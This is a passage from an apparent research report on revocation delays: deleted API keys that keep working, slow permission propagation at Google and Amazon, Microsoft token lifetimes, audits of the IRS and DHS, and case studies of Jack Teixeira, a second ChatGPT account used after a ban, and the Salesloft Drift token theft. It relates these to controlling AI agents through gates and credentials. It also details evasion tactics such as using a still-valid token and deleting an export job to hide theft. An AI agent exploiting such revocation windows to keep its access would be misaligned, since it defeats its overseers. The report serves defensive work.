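*Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) describes a design for sharing computing between organisations. As with self-contained OAuth tokens, such a system can either distribute notice of revocations or issue short-lived credentials. The design relies on credentials expiring and leaves immediate revocation for future work.

The certificate rules allow the same choice. Since March 2026, certificates that last at most seven days have not needed to include revocation information. Let's Encrypt offers one that lasts 160 hours. The purchasing agent could make 192,000 calls in that time.

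Expiry works even if no revocation message gets through. A client with a working clock will refuse an expired certificate even when an attacker has blocked its network connection. But every legitimate holder has to keep renewing, so a long enough outage at the issuer locks everyone out. A five-minute token needs twelve times as many renewals as a one-hour token and leaves only minutes to repair the issuer.

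### Deleted keys at Google and Amazon

*Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports ten trials run over two days for the security company Aikido. In each, the testers created a Google API key (a string that a program sends to identify itself), deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second with it until Google had accepted none for several minutes. The deleted key kept working for nearly 8 minutes in the shortest trial and nearly 23 in the longest, with a median of about 16. Google told users on the deletion screen that a deleted key could no longer make requests.

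One minute after deletion, 79% of requests made with the key succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. In five more trials, the testers sent requests from three regions at once. The median success rate over the whole period was 22% from the Asian region and about 49% from the American and European ones.

An engineer therefore can't confirm a deletion by trying the key once. At a success rate of 22%, a single request with a key that still works fails 78% of the time. If requests were independent, ten in a row would all fail about 8% of the time.

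Ten trials by a security vendor are a small sample, and Leon notes that a higher request rate might have revealed a longer delay. But the test is simple, and a check a few weeks later gave similar results. Deleting one of Google's newer Gemini keys took effect in about a minute, and deleting a service account key took effect in about five seconds, so Google's size doesn't seem to explain the delay. Google first declined to treat the delay as a security problem, then reopened the report as a top-priority bug on 22 May 2026, so deletion may take effect faster now than it did in the tests.

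For Amazon's cloud service, AWS, Leon cites a delay of four seconds that another researcher, Eduard Agavriloae, found for deleted access keys.

Leon recommends treating the deletion of a Google API key as a 30-minute operation. If the invented company deleted a key at 10:00, its risk register should show "revocation pending" and someone should monitor the key's use until 10:30.

### What Google and Amazon say about changed permissions

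A company may want to keep an agent's account and remove only some of its permissions. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* estimates how long such changes take. A change to an access policy typically takes 2 minutes to reach every server and can take 7 minutes or longer. A change to a group's membership typically takes several minutes and can take hours or longer. Changes to groups inside other groups usually take longer still.

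Google also states that adding someone to a group generally takes effect faster than removing them. A company that implements risk status through groups could stop a high-risk agent from paying suppliers by removing it from a group that is allowed to pay them, or by adding it to a group that a policy forbids to pay them. Based on Google's description, the second method should usually end the agent's access sooner. Changing the agent's access directly in a policy should be faster than either.

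These are Google's estimates, and there is little independent evidence to compare them with. *Delays in Google IAM permissions propagating*, a notice from the biomedical research platform Terra, reports delays of a couple of minutes to, in rare cases, a few hours. But those delays were in gaining access, and removal may take longer.

AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* explains why changes take time but doesn't say how long. Amazon has to copy them between servers and regions, and some servers use stored data until it expires. The same delay affects the tags that AWS uses for attribute-based access control, so a new risk rating stored in a tag would also take effect late. AWS advises customers to verify that a change has spread before production work depends on it, which also makes sense after an emergency revocation.

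### Microsoft's tokens and continuous access evaluation

Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations, issues access tokens that last 60 to 90 minutes and refresh tokens that can last 14 days or more (Mohammad, *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold*, 2024). If an administrator disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, the current access token still works for up to 90 minutes (Insinuator, *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID*, 2026). The purchasing agent could make 1,800 calls in 90 minutes.

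Microsoft tried issuing shorter-lived tokens but found that they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk. Graslie notes in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that an attacker may still do damage before a short-lived token expires.

Microsoft's alternative, continuous access evaluation, is based on CAEP, the standard for sending such notices between systems. It works roughly as follows:

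1. Entra ID records an event, such as a disabled account, a changed password or a higher user risk.
2. It notifies services that subscribe to these events, such as Exchange, Microsoft's e-mail service.
3. When the user's program next presents its old token, Exchange rejects it and tells the program to get a new one.
4. Entra ID refuses to issue a new token if the account no longer qualifies.

The scheme covers only services that support it and programs that can handle the instruction in the third step. It is meant to respond almost immediately, but Microsoft warns that the event can take up to 15 minutes to reach a service.

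Services also differ in which events they act on. In May 2024, according to Microsoft, Exchange and Teams acted when a user's risk rating rose, but SharePoint, its file-sharing service, did not. All three acted when an administrator revoked a user's access. A higher risk rating could therefore end someone's e-mail session while she kept reading files in SharePoint. Microsoft may have changed this since, so a company should check each service it uses.

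Because services can reject these tokens early, Microsoft also makes them last longer. Their maximum life is 28 hours. This reduces renewals, but a missed notice then does much more harm than it would with an ordinary token. Let q be the chance that a notice never takes effect. Using the longest documented times, the average exposure is

15 × (1 − q) + 1,680 × q minutes

An ordinary token allows at most 90 minutes of access after revocation. If more than about 4.5% of notices failed, or roughly one in 22, the company would be safer on average with ordinary tokens and no notices. Nobody appears to have published the real failure rate.

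On the web, browser makers have relied more on early expiry, while Microsoft has lengthened tokens and relies on notices. Microsoft's choice is reasonable for its own services because it can make them subscribe to the notices and monitor whether they respond. It makes less sense for an agent whose tools belong to many companies.

### Revocation in a small test system

A test on a single machine shows how fast revocation can be when the detector connects directly to the gate. In *Optional Traps* (2026), researchers set up a decoy login page that no legitimate program had any reason to use, and gave a simulated attacker a valid token. When the attacker tried to log in to the decoy, the alert automatically revoked the attacker's access. The gate refused the token no more than 303 milliseconds after the login attempt began. A legitimate program then completed all 100 of its requests.

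Unlike most other measurements, the 303 milliseconds include detection and recording as well as propagation. But the whole test ran on one small rented server, so no message had to cross a large network. The test also used an unusually clear signal. A company watching for suspicious orders would need longer to decide that something was wrong.

### Credentials and agents that nobody switches off

All these delays begin when a person or an automatic alarm revokes a credential. Many credentials stay active because neither does so. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) used nine snapshots of the web to track working credentials that website owners had accidentally published in their pages. The credentials stayed public for 12 months on average and 60 at most. In the first month, the number of active credentials fell by only 10%. Publishing a key changes the actual risk, so these months count as part of the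 detection and recording delays.

AI agents also keep access that nobody is using. Arrakis Security, which sells protection for agents, examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% in the previous 180. These idle agents kept their credentials and connections. Of all the agents examined, 19% used keys or tokens that never expired.

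Some of these agents run infrequently. An agent that prepares a quarterly report is inactive for about 90 days at a time, so Arrakis would count it among the 76% for part of each quarter. A quarterly schedule can't explain the 44%, because such an agent would have run within 180 days. Some of the 44% may have annual or seasonal jobs, but most of the others have probably been abandoned.

Arrakis's customers may not be typical, and as a security vendor it benefits if companies worry about forgotten agents. Its data also measure inactivity rather than failed revocation, since the companies may not have tried to remove these agents' access. About a quarter of the idle agents would start if someone outside the company sent a message to the right web address, so an agent that has been idle for six months could begin work again with all its old permissions.

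### The delays compared

The last column of the table gives the most calls the purchasing agent could make during each delay, at one call every three seconds, rounded up.

| Access that continues | Delay | Kind of evidence | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token after an alert from a decoy login | 0.3 seconds | Laboratory test, *Optional Traps* | 1 |
| Deleted AWS access key | 4 seconds | Measurement that Leon cites | 2 |
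| Deleted Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Measurement, Leon | 2 |
| Request at a gate that polls every 5 seconds | At most 5.2 seconds | Laboratory test, *Sovereign Execution Broker* | 2 |
| Deleted Gemini key, newer type | About 1 minute | Measurement, Leon | 20 |
| Google permission after a policy change | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer | Provider's estimate, Google Cloud | 40 to 140 or more |
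| Microsoft token with continuous access evaluation | Up to 15 minutes | Provider's statement, Microsoft | 300 |
| Deleted Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes, median 16 | Measurement, Leon | 160 to 460, median 320 |
| Microsoft token without it | Up to 90 minutes | Token lifetime, Mohammad | 1,800 |
| Google permission after a group change | Several minutes, possibly hours or longer | Provider's estimate, Google Cloud | 1,200 for each hour |
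| Revoked certificate before the authority updates its list | Up to 24 hours | Industry rule | 28,800 |
| Long-lived Microsoft token if no notice arrives | Up to 28 hours | Token lifetime | 33,600 |
| Revoked certificate if the client never checks | Up to 200 days | Industry rule | 5,760,000 |
| Credential published on a website | 12 months on average | Measurement, *Keys on Doormats* | About 10.5 million |

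No published controlled test appears to cover Microsoft's 15-minute figure, how long Google takes to remove a permission or a group member, or any permission change at AWS. *Temporal Analysis of X.509 Revocations and their Statuses* (Halim, Danielsson and colleagues) followed 36 million certificates for 120 days and measured how often authorities revoked them, but not how soon browsers or other programs refused the revoked ones.

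The missing measurement for AI agents is the time from a new risk rating to the first refused call in a company's live system. Leon's tests start when someone deletes a key, so they leave out the earlier delays in detection and recording. They end when the key stops working, so they also leave out the derived tokens and unfinished jobs that Zhu and Wang describe.

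## What audits and surveys find

Official auditors look up when a person's status changed and check whether their access ended afterwards. Most of these audits cover people who left their organisation in the ordinary way, but a few cover people whom an organisation had judged unsuitable for access, a judgement closer to a high risk rating.

### Contractors who failed background checks

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. TIGTA's *Assessment of Processes to Grant Access to Sensitive Systems* (2024) covers 5,068 contractors with access to at least one of 276 systems that process personal data. Contractors generally need a favourable background investigation to get access and favourable results in later ones to keep it. After an unfavourable result, IRS rules require the agency to suspend or disable access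 immediately.

On 13 July 2023, 19 of the contractors had an unfavourable result on file, and all 19 still had access to the IRS network and sensitive systems. The IRS had sent a denial notice for each of them to the official responsible for overseeing that contractor, but none of those officials suspended or disabled the access. Faster detection or messaging would therefore have made no difference.

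In November, the IRS disabled network access for eight of the 19, at least 15 weeks after the July date. The full delay may have been much longer. An IRS spokesperson cited privacy and would not disclose how long the contractors had kept their access (Hussein, 2024, *IRS watchdog*, Associated Press).

The other 11 contractors later received favourable results, which supports suspending access after an unfavourable result instead of removing it permanently. It doesn't justify leaving access in place, because in July nobody knew which 11 would be cleared. TIGTA didn't test whether any of the 19 had taken data.

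To calculate how often the IRS failed to remove access after an unfavourable result, the auditors would need to count everyone who received one, including people who lost their access promptly. The figure of 19 out of 5,068, about 0.4%, doesn't measure this, because most of the 5,068 had no unfavourable result.

The IRS agreed with TIGTA's recommendation. It planned to train the responsible officials, which would still leave the removals to them, and to study whether it could automate the removals. Automation would require connecting several IRS systems to the Treasury's personnel system. TIGTA objected that the target date of January 2026 was too late for training and a feasibility study.

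### A notice that never went out

Two years later, TIGTA found a similar failure one step earlier. *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026) examines a cloud platform that brings together taxpayer data from across the agency. The IRS records who may use the platform in a system called BEARS. Removing a user's entitlement in BEARS didn't lock the user out of the platform. BEARS was supposed to notify the platform team, which would then remove the user.

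For some users, the IRS had set up the notices incorrectly, so the team received none. BEARS showed that these users had no entitlement, but they could still log in, much as agent P could keep reading a file after its clearance fell to Low. TIGTA redacted the number of users. Some of these users did log in and had access to 38 datasets, one of which holds records on more than 360 million individual taxpayers. The access logs showed no unauthorised access to taxpayer records.

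The platform team also found these users in its own account review and removed them immediately. Regularly comparing the two lists therefore revealed a fault that the notices had not, though only after a delay.

TIGTA recommended timely notice to whoever can remove access, and the IRS agreed. But an official can receive a notice and do nothing, as the cases of the 19 contractors had already shown. TIGTA's recommendation to automate account management is more promising, but it depends on a secure connection between the IRS and Treasury networks, and the IRS estimated that automation would take another nine months.

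The divided responsibility also slows the disabling of inactive accounts. IRS rules require accounts to be disabled after 90 days without use, but the IRS can't do this itself because the Treasury runs the cloud service. The Treasury disables accounts once a month, and the process takes another two weeks, so an unused account could stay open for about 135 days after its last use.

### Staff on leave and staff who have left

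The largest numbers come from a change of status unrelated to misconduct. In 2025, nearly 21,500 IRS employees were on administrative leave after accepting an offer to resign later. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that in June, about 17,000 of them (79%) still had network access and over 14,000 (65%) could still use at least one sensitive system. They had no business reason for this access. At first, the IRS also had no policy for collecting or disabling their identity cards, which give access to buildings and computer systems.

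The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, separately reached the same conclusion. Its *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026) says the IRS did not consistently remove these employees' access to some systems. GAO put the details in a restricted report. The IRS agreed with GAO's recommendations.

Press reports give results from several audits of departed workers. MeriTalk covered IRS staff who used their own devices for work. The Washington Times (2024) took its figures from TIGTA's *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024). Within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ExecutiveGov and HSToday reported on Customs and Border Protection and the emergency agency FEMA, and MeriTalk covered Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

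| Agency | Records examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| IRS, sensitive systems (TIGTA) | 91,661 users | 279 leavers still had access; for 276 of them, 6 to 502 days had passed |
| IRS, own devices (MeriTalk) | 52 leavers | 23 (44%) still had access |
| IRS, contractors (The Washington Times) | 18,454 people listed as active | 10% should have been listed as separated, and 13 of those still had network access |
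| Customs and Border Protection (ExecutiveGov) | A sample of accounts | 20% not disabled promptly |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (MeriTalk) | Accounts of people who left or changed jobs | 84% still active after the last day |
| FEMA (HSToday) | Accounts of leavers | 75% still active after the last workday |

The percentages aren't comparable. An account that FEMA closed the morning after someone left would count towards the 75%, although the exposure would be small. The 502 days at the IRS are more worrying, but all 279 of those leavers had lost their network access, and the IRS argued that without it they shouldn't be able to reach any sensitive system. TIGTA then checked for the reverse and found 20 other leavers who had lost their access to sensitive systems but still had network access.

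The IRS's argument works only if every route to a sensitive system passes through a network account that the IRS controls. BEARS records weren't enough to confirm this, because they listed 1,664 people with access to a system but no network access. Most were criminal investigators whose network access the IRS had never entered in BEARS. Another 98 worked for TIGTA and used its own network, whose accounts BEARS didn't track.

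The IRS removed the 23 device users' access on 2 October 2025, one day after TIGTA raised the matter and at least two months after the last of them had left. Nothing had prompted the IRS to remove it sooner. The IRS provided evidence that none of the 23 had used its network after leaving.

### Bans that depend on another organisation

New Jersey can disqualify people from working in schools for criminal convictions, but the employer has to remove them and confirm the removal to the state. New Jersey 101.5's *Dozens of NJ school, bus staff convicted of crimes still got paid* describes a state audit in which employers had not confirmed the removal in 20 of 36 cases. On average, more than 18 months had passed since the disqualification letter.

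Without a confirmation, the state can't tell whether the person was still working. The auditors recommended that the state follow up, "repeatedly if necessary". The education department disputed the audit.

Alerts can also go to the wrong organisation. Rap Back, a service of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation, monitors people for new arrests after their first background check. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services found that some of its alerts weren't reaching the right state agency.

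### Continuous vetting of clearance holders

The US government applies the same idea to people with security clearances. Automated checks search criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records at any time, so the government doesn't have to wait years for the next investigation. GAO, citing the council that runs the reforms, says all national security personnel are now enrolled.

An alert from these checks doesn't suspend access automatically. It opens a case for a person to decide, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting* explains:

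1. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) receives an alert and assesses whether it is valid and worth investigating.
2. Investigators gather facts, and adjudicators decide whether the person should keep the clearance.
3. The agency works with the person to resolve the problem or, in some cases, suspends or revokes the clearance.

An employer must deny access to classified material as soon as the government notifies it of a suspension, according to *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee*. A suspension therefore comes much closer than an alert to blocking access directly, although the employer still has to act on it.

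An incident report, which an employer or agency files in the clearance database, also doesn't by itself affect a person's access, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearances with Incident Reports in DISS* (2025). One reader wrote that a report had been on file since the previous October and that nobody from the government had been in touch.

It makes sense to have a person check an alert before access is suspended, because a database may match the wrong person and a suspension can stop someone from doing their job. This check can be fast. The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* describes a case in which an alert about an arrest warrant for attempted murder arrived the day after the incident. Staff validated the alert immediately and told the suspect's security manager and the police. The police arrested the suspect, who also lost access.

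DCSA chose that case as a success, so it doesn't show how long the delay usually is. Better evidence is scarce because the government's data are poor. GAO (2025) examined clearance data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and classed 86% of the continuous-vetting data as inaccurate or incomplete. The government's own *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* acknowledges more than small errors, with a third of the timeliness figures off by more than 20%. No public audit appears to have measured the time from an alert to the loss of system access.

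In September 2026, contractors asked DCSA for expected processing times. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that, according to a manager at the contractor MANTECH, unresolved alerts had delayed employees' moves to new posts or programmes. An open alert can therefore delay new access without removing existing access, much as a token service can refuse to renew a token that still works.

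When someone's clearance is suspended, the people who work with them need to know. After reviewing one such case, the State Department's inspector general (State Department OIG, 2024) recommended prompt notification of clearance decisions. It also asked the department to consider whether to notify supervisors and colleagues.

### Access that auditors cannot see

Auditors compare records with other records, so they miss any access that nobody wrote down, such as the payment key that an engineer at the invented company once pasted into a script. They can also miss systems when the records don't match. In the 2024 evaluation, TIGTA left out 88 of the 364 sensitive systems it began with, nearly a quarter, because it couldn't match them to BEARS, which used different names.

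A count on a single day also misses late removals that have already been completed. If the IRS took six months to remove someone's access but finished on 12 July, that person wouldn't appear among the 19.

An inspector general found that none of four US defence intelligence agencies consistently updated its personnel database after a finding of misconduct or a revoked clearance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Poor security policies put national security at risk at defense intelligence agencies*. Where an update is missing, an auditor who relied on the database would not see that the person's status had changed, and so could not tell that access was removed late.

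Incomplete records also limited an audit of DHS identity cards. FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors* reports that auditors examined 137,375 cardholders who had left during a four-year period. DHS's plan allowed 18 hours to end a leaver's access, but the auditors could not establish the exact scale of the problem because of gaps in DHS's data. DHS accepted that there was a problem but disputed its size, according to The Intercept (2022). It had promised similar reforms after an audit in 2018.

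Even an accurate record of a removal may become inaccurate later. FedScoop reports that more than 76,000 network users at Customs and Border Protection could use a highly privileged service account. The account let them change passwords and access permissions, so any of them could probably have restored access that the agency had removed.

### Surveys of companies that use AI agents

None of these audits measures how quickly an AI agent loses access. The available figures come mostly from surveys, many of them by companies that sell security products. Delinea, which sells identity security, surveyed IT and security leaders for a report in October 2026. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* gives these results:

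- 99.7% said their organisation had a formal policy on the data that AI tools and agents could access.
- About 51% of organisations checked AI access against policy in real time.
- 42% had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended.
- 36% of IT respondents could always trace an AI access event involving sensitive data to the person who authorised it.

If the first two figures describe the same organisations, nearly half have a policy but don't check it when an agent acts. Fewer than one in five respondents detected their most recent case of out-of-scope access as it happened, and many took a day or longer to detect it.

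Help Net Security's article doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the questions. Depending on the wording, an organisation whose tokens expire after an hour might say that it has an automatic way to remove access, or that it doesn't, because the token can outlast the session. The 42% could therefore include organisations with very different exposure.

The 99.7% also looks too high to describe companies in general. The Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) puts the share with a formal AI policy at 37%. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports 38% with a "formal, comprehensive" policy, up from 28% in 2025. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, doesn't sell an identity product. Delinea asked about a narrower kind of policy, which may explain some of the difference. It may also have surveyed organisations further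 ahead with AI.

Estimates of enforcement vary almost as widely. Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* drew on over 2,000 IT decision-makers who were already using or piloting AI, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Forces Trade-Off Between Speed and Identity Security* (2026). Netskope, which published the *2026 AI Security Report*, sells cloud security. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access*, written by an executive at the identity company JumpCloud, cites JumpCloud's survey of 800 IT leaders in the UK and US.

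| Survey | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Delinea, October (Help Net Security) | Checks AI access against policy in real time | 51% |
| Delinea, earlier in 2026 (Delinea) | Validates use by AI and other non-human accounts in real time | 30% |
| JumpCloud (ITPro) | Has controls to govern non-human accounts | 21% |
| Netskope | Has governance that enforces security and policy in real time | 7% |

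The questions in Delinea's two surveys differed, so the rise from 30% to 51% doesn't show that enforcement improved during 2026. Each vendor also sells a remedy for the gap it reports and chose the questions used to measure it. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but even by the highest figure, about half of organisations lack a real-time check.

Surveys also measure what people believe about their systems. In Delinea's earlier survey, 82% of respondents were very confident that they could discover their non-human accounts, yet 90% had at least one gap in what they could see. An IRS manager answering a survey in early 2023 might honestly have said that the agency cut off contractors after an unfavourable result, because the rule required it and the notices had gone out. TIGTA found the 19 exceptions by checking the accounts.

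### Where audits and surveys agree

The audits and surveys both suggest that organisations often have a rule for ending access but no mechanism to carry it out. The IRS required immediate suspension and relied on officials to do it. In Delinea's October survey, some organisations removed agents' access on a schedule, waited for an audit or relied on employees to disconnect the tools. ISACA makes a similar point about emergencies, arguing that an organisation is weaker than it looks on paper if it can't quickly say who can halt an AI process, under what conditions and how soon.

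The audits and surveys also find that the records needed to revoke access correctly are often missing. The IRS struggled to list its sensitive systems, and only about a third of the IT respondents in Delinea's survey could always trace an agent's access to the person who authorised it.

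## Cases in which a changed risk status did or did not end access

An auditor's count shows how many people kept their access after a change of status, but usually not why. A case report can follow one person or one piece of software from the first sign of risk to the end of access and identify the step that failed. An Air Force unit recorded concerns about one of its members but did not remove his access. OpenAI banned an account, but the account's owner also used another. A software company revoked stolen tokens two days after the last known theft.

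### Jack Teixeira's access to classified intelligence

Jack Teixeira, a junior computer specialist at an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, helped maintain classified systems. These included JWICS, a US government network that carries top-secret intelligence. He posted what he read there on the chat service Discord. He pleaded guilty in March 2024 and received a 15-year prison sentence that November.

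The Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691) Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) sets out what his unit had noticed before his arrest:

| Date | Event | Written record | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | A background check turns up some negative information | Not shared with his unit | He receives a top-secret clearance |
| About February 2022 | He starts posting classified information, by the FBI's estimate | None | None |
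| July or August 2022 | Someone sees him reading intelligence | None | His supervisor is told |
| 15 September 2022 | A colleague sees him reading intelligence again and copying something onto a sticky note | Memo | Orders to shred the note, stop taking notes and stop research he doesn't need for his job |
| 25 October 2022 | At a briefing, he seems to cite top-secret material he has no reason to know | Memo | Order to stop his "deep dives" |
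| About January 2023 | He starts posting photographs of documents | None | None |
| 30 January 2023 | A colleague sees him reading intelligence again | Memo | Security officials hear a much milder version |
| 13 April 2023 | The FBI arrests him | | |

He was arrested 210 days after the first memo and 73 days after the last. Throughout that time, his supervisors responded with orders, and he kept his login. The orders worked only if he obeyed them, and the incident on 30 January showed that he hadn't. Surapani and colleagues' objection to controlling an AI agent through its prompt applies here too.

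The unit had detected and recorded the risk, but the memos did not reach anyone who could restrict his access. Even in January, the security officials received neither copies of the memos nor an accurate description of the incidents, so they opened no further inquiry.

Some members of the wing thought that telling a supervisor was enough, and inconsistent written guidance contributed to that mistake. But the Inspector General found that three people knew they had to report Teixeira to security officials and deliberately didn't. Some who knew the fuller story feared that security officials might "overreact". Staff who expect any report to end a colleague's career will want to be very sure before making one.

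The disciplinary system gave supervisors another reason to write a memo and take no further action. Because Teixeira was serving under federal orders, his local commanders had to coordinate formal discipline with a squadron at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland, which some witnesses said took extra time. According to the Inspector General, supervisors might therefore settle for a verbal warning or an informal memo, and a number of airmen accumulated memos without proper oversight.

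The Inspector General concluded that a full report from any of the three would probably have led to restrictions on Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months. That seems right for the later part of the leak, since a report in September or October would have come before the photographs. But the FBI estimates that he had already been posting for five or six months when anyone first noticed him reading intelligence, so even an immediate response would not have prevented those earlier posts.

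His login also gave him more access than his job required. He needed to get into JWICS to maintain it, but he didn't need to read the intelligence on it. The "need to know" rule was supposed to separate the two. A US executive order of 1995 defines need to know as a judgement by the person who holds the information. The holder of a paper file can ask why a colleague wants to see it, but on a network the colleague can open the page without asking anyone, so there may be no one to make that judgement.

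Many people in the wing assumed that a clearance and a login gave them permission to read whatever they could find. The unit had also encouraged its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. This made it harder for a colleague to object when one of them showed an interest in the intelligence itself. At night, a crew of three could be alone in the secure area, and no control monitored what they printed.

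The Air National Guard acted forcefully once it knew who was responsible. It disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and the wing's commander lost his post (MPR News, *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members*, 2023). The Guard also took Teixeira's whole intelligence group off its mission, and other Air Force units were still doing the group's work that December. Restricting one airman's account in September 2022 would have been far less disruptive.

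### The account that OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account of hers in June 2025. The dates below come mainly from a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026).

| Date | Event |
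|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's automated system detects the account and sends it to human reviewers |
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the account but does not refer it to the police |
| Date not given | The shooter uses a second account |
| 10 February 2026 | The shooting |
| After the release of the shooter's name | OpenAI discovers the second account and gives it to the police |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI discloses the second account in its letter |

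In June, the reviewers had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The system handled the first decision much as a company would want, since a flag led to a human decision and a ban within the same month. Staff considered a police referral but decided against it (CP24, 2026). O'Leary explains that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

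The automated system may have used stronger language. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quotes an allegation, from a lawsuit filed in April on behalf of an injured child, that the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". This doesn't necessarily contradict O'Leary, because an automated system can flag an account under a category that includes planning, and a reviewer can then decide that the messages don't show a credible and imminent plan. The label doesn't establish whether the reviewers were right.

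The reports of a second account all rest on OpenAI's statements. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports O'Leary's letter, and OPB also attributes the information to the company. The evidence is still fairly strong, because OpenAI was admitting a failure of its own safeguards and had given the account to the police. O'Leary doesn't say when the shooter opened the account, what she discussed there or whether the automated system ever flagged it, but according to OPB, OpenAI has said that she created it after the ban and continued to talk to ChatGPT.

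The ban therefore blocked one account but did not keep the person from using another. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who returned, but it missed her. The company found the second account only once it had her name, at least 225 days after the ban.

Teixeira's unit knew who he was but never restricted his login. OpenAI closed the account it knew about but failed to connect the other account to the same person. Employers have less trouble with second accounts because they create their employees' accounts, so a suspended employee can't normally make another one, while anyone can sign up again for a service open to the public. A gate such as Khan's SoundGate has the same problem with AI agents that can start new runs.

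A more effective ban might not have prevented the shooting. It would have ended her access to ChatGPT, but no published evidence shows that the attack depended on that access. A police referral could have led to an intervention outside ChatGPT, although nobody can know whether the police would have acted or what they would have found.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria for referring users to the police to recognize that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it had banned in June. The change will probably also lead the company to refer more harmless people. If a service had 300 million users and wrongly referred one in a million, it would refer 300 harmless people.

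O'Leary also promised to improve detection of returning users, with priority for the most dangerous, and to regularly review the thresholds that trigger a flag. She doesn't say in the letter how many returning users the existing system had caught or missed, so readers can't judge from it how much detection needs to improve.

### The stolen Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections, and anyone who stole a token could read a company's records without logging in as an employee.

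*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the theft and the response as Google's security researchers saw them. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published its own timeline.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder explores Salesloft's and Drift's systems |
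| Later, exact date not given | The intruder takes customers' tokens from Drift's cloud storage environment |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder exports data from many companies' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The intruder reads e-mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft, working with Salesforce, revokes all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
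| 25 August | Cloudflare disables Drift's user account and revokes its client ID and secrets |
| 28 August | Google confirms the e-mail theft, revokes the Drift Email tokens and disables the connection |
| 26 to 29 August | Cloudflare replaces 104 of its own API tokens that it found in the stolen data |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

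Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, according to a statement by Larsen quoted in Cyber Jill's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. That figure is not a count of confirmed thefts. In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed they were affected.

The revocation on 20 August came 12 days after the first known theft from Salesforce and two days after the last. It may have prevented further thefts. Larsen and colleagues don't give the date of the first alarm, so their account doesn't show how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow action afterwards.

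The start of the exposure is even less clear. When CyberScoop covered Salesloft's investigation, the company had still not explained how the intruder got into its account on GitHub, a service for storing code. The intruder downloaded code from the account and added a guest user. A guest user is another way in, and changing a stolen password wouldn't necessarily remove it.

### How quickly the data left Cloudflare

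The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August, took some data the next day and spent several hours on 14 August studying how the account was organised. The main theft began at 11:11:56 on 17 August. The intruder exported the text of Cloudflare's customer-support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

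Once that export started, only a very fast revocation could have interrupted it. Microsoft's notices and the deletion of a Google API key can each take several times as long as the export did. Nearly 109 hours passed between the first login and the start of the main theft, but during that time Cloudflare didn't yet know that anyone had stolen the token.

A limit on the number of calls might not have helped either. Cloudflare's log of notable actions inside its Salesforce account has about twenty entries, and a single export job took most of the data. Even if the intruder made some requests that aren't in the log, Parakhin's 50-operation credential could have allowed the whole theft. He measures harm by counting operations, which works when each one does a similar amount of damage, as with small purchases, but is a poor measure when one request can copy an entire database.

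### What the thief could still use

The revocation on 20 August covered Drift's connections to Salesforce because Salesloft believed that only customers with that connection were affected. Eight days later, Google found that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email. Those tokens had remained valid for 19 days after their first known misuse. Google then advised companies to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

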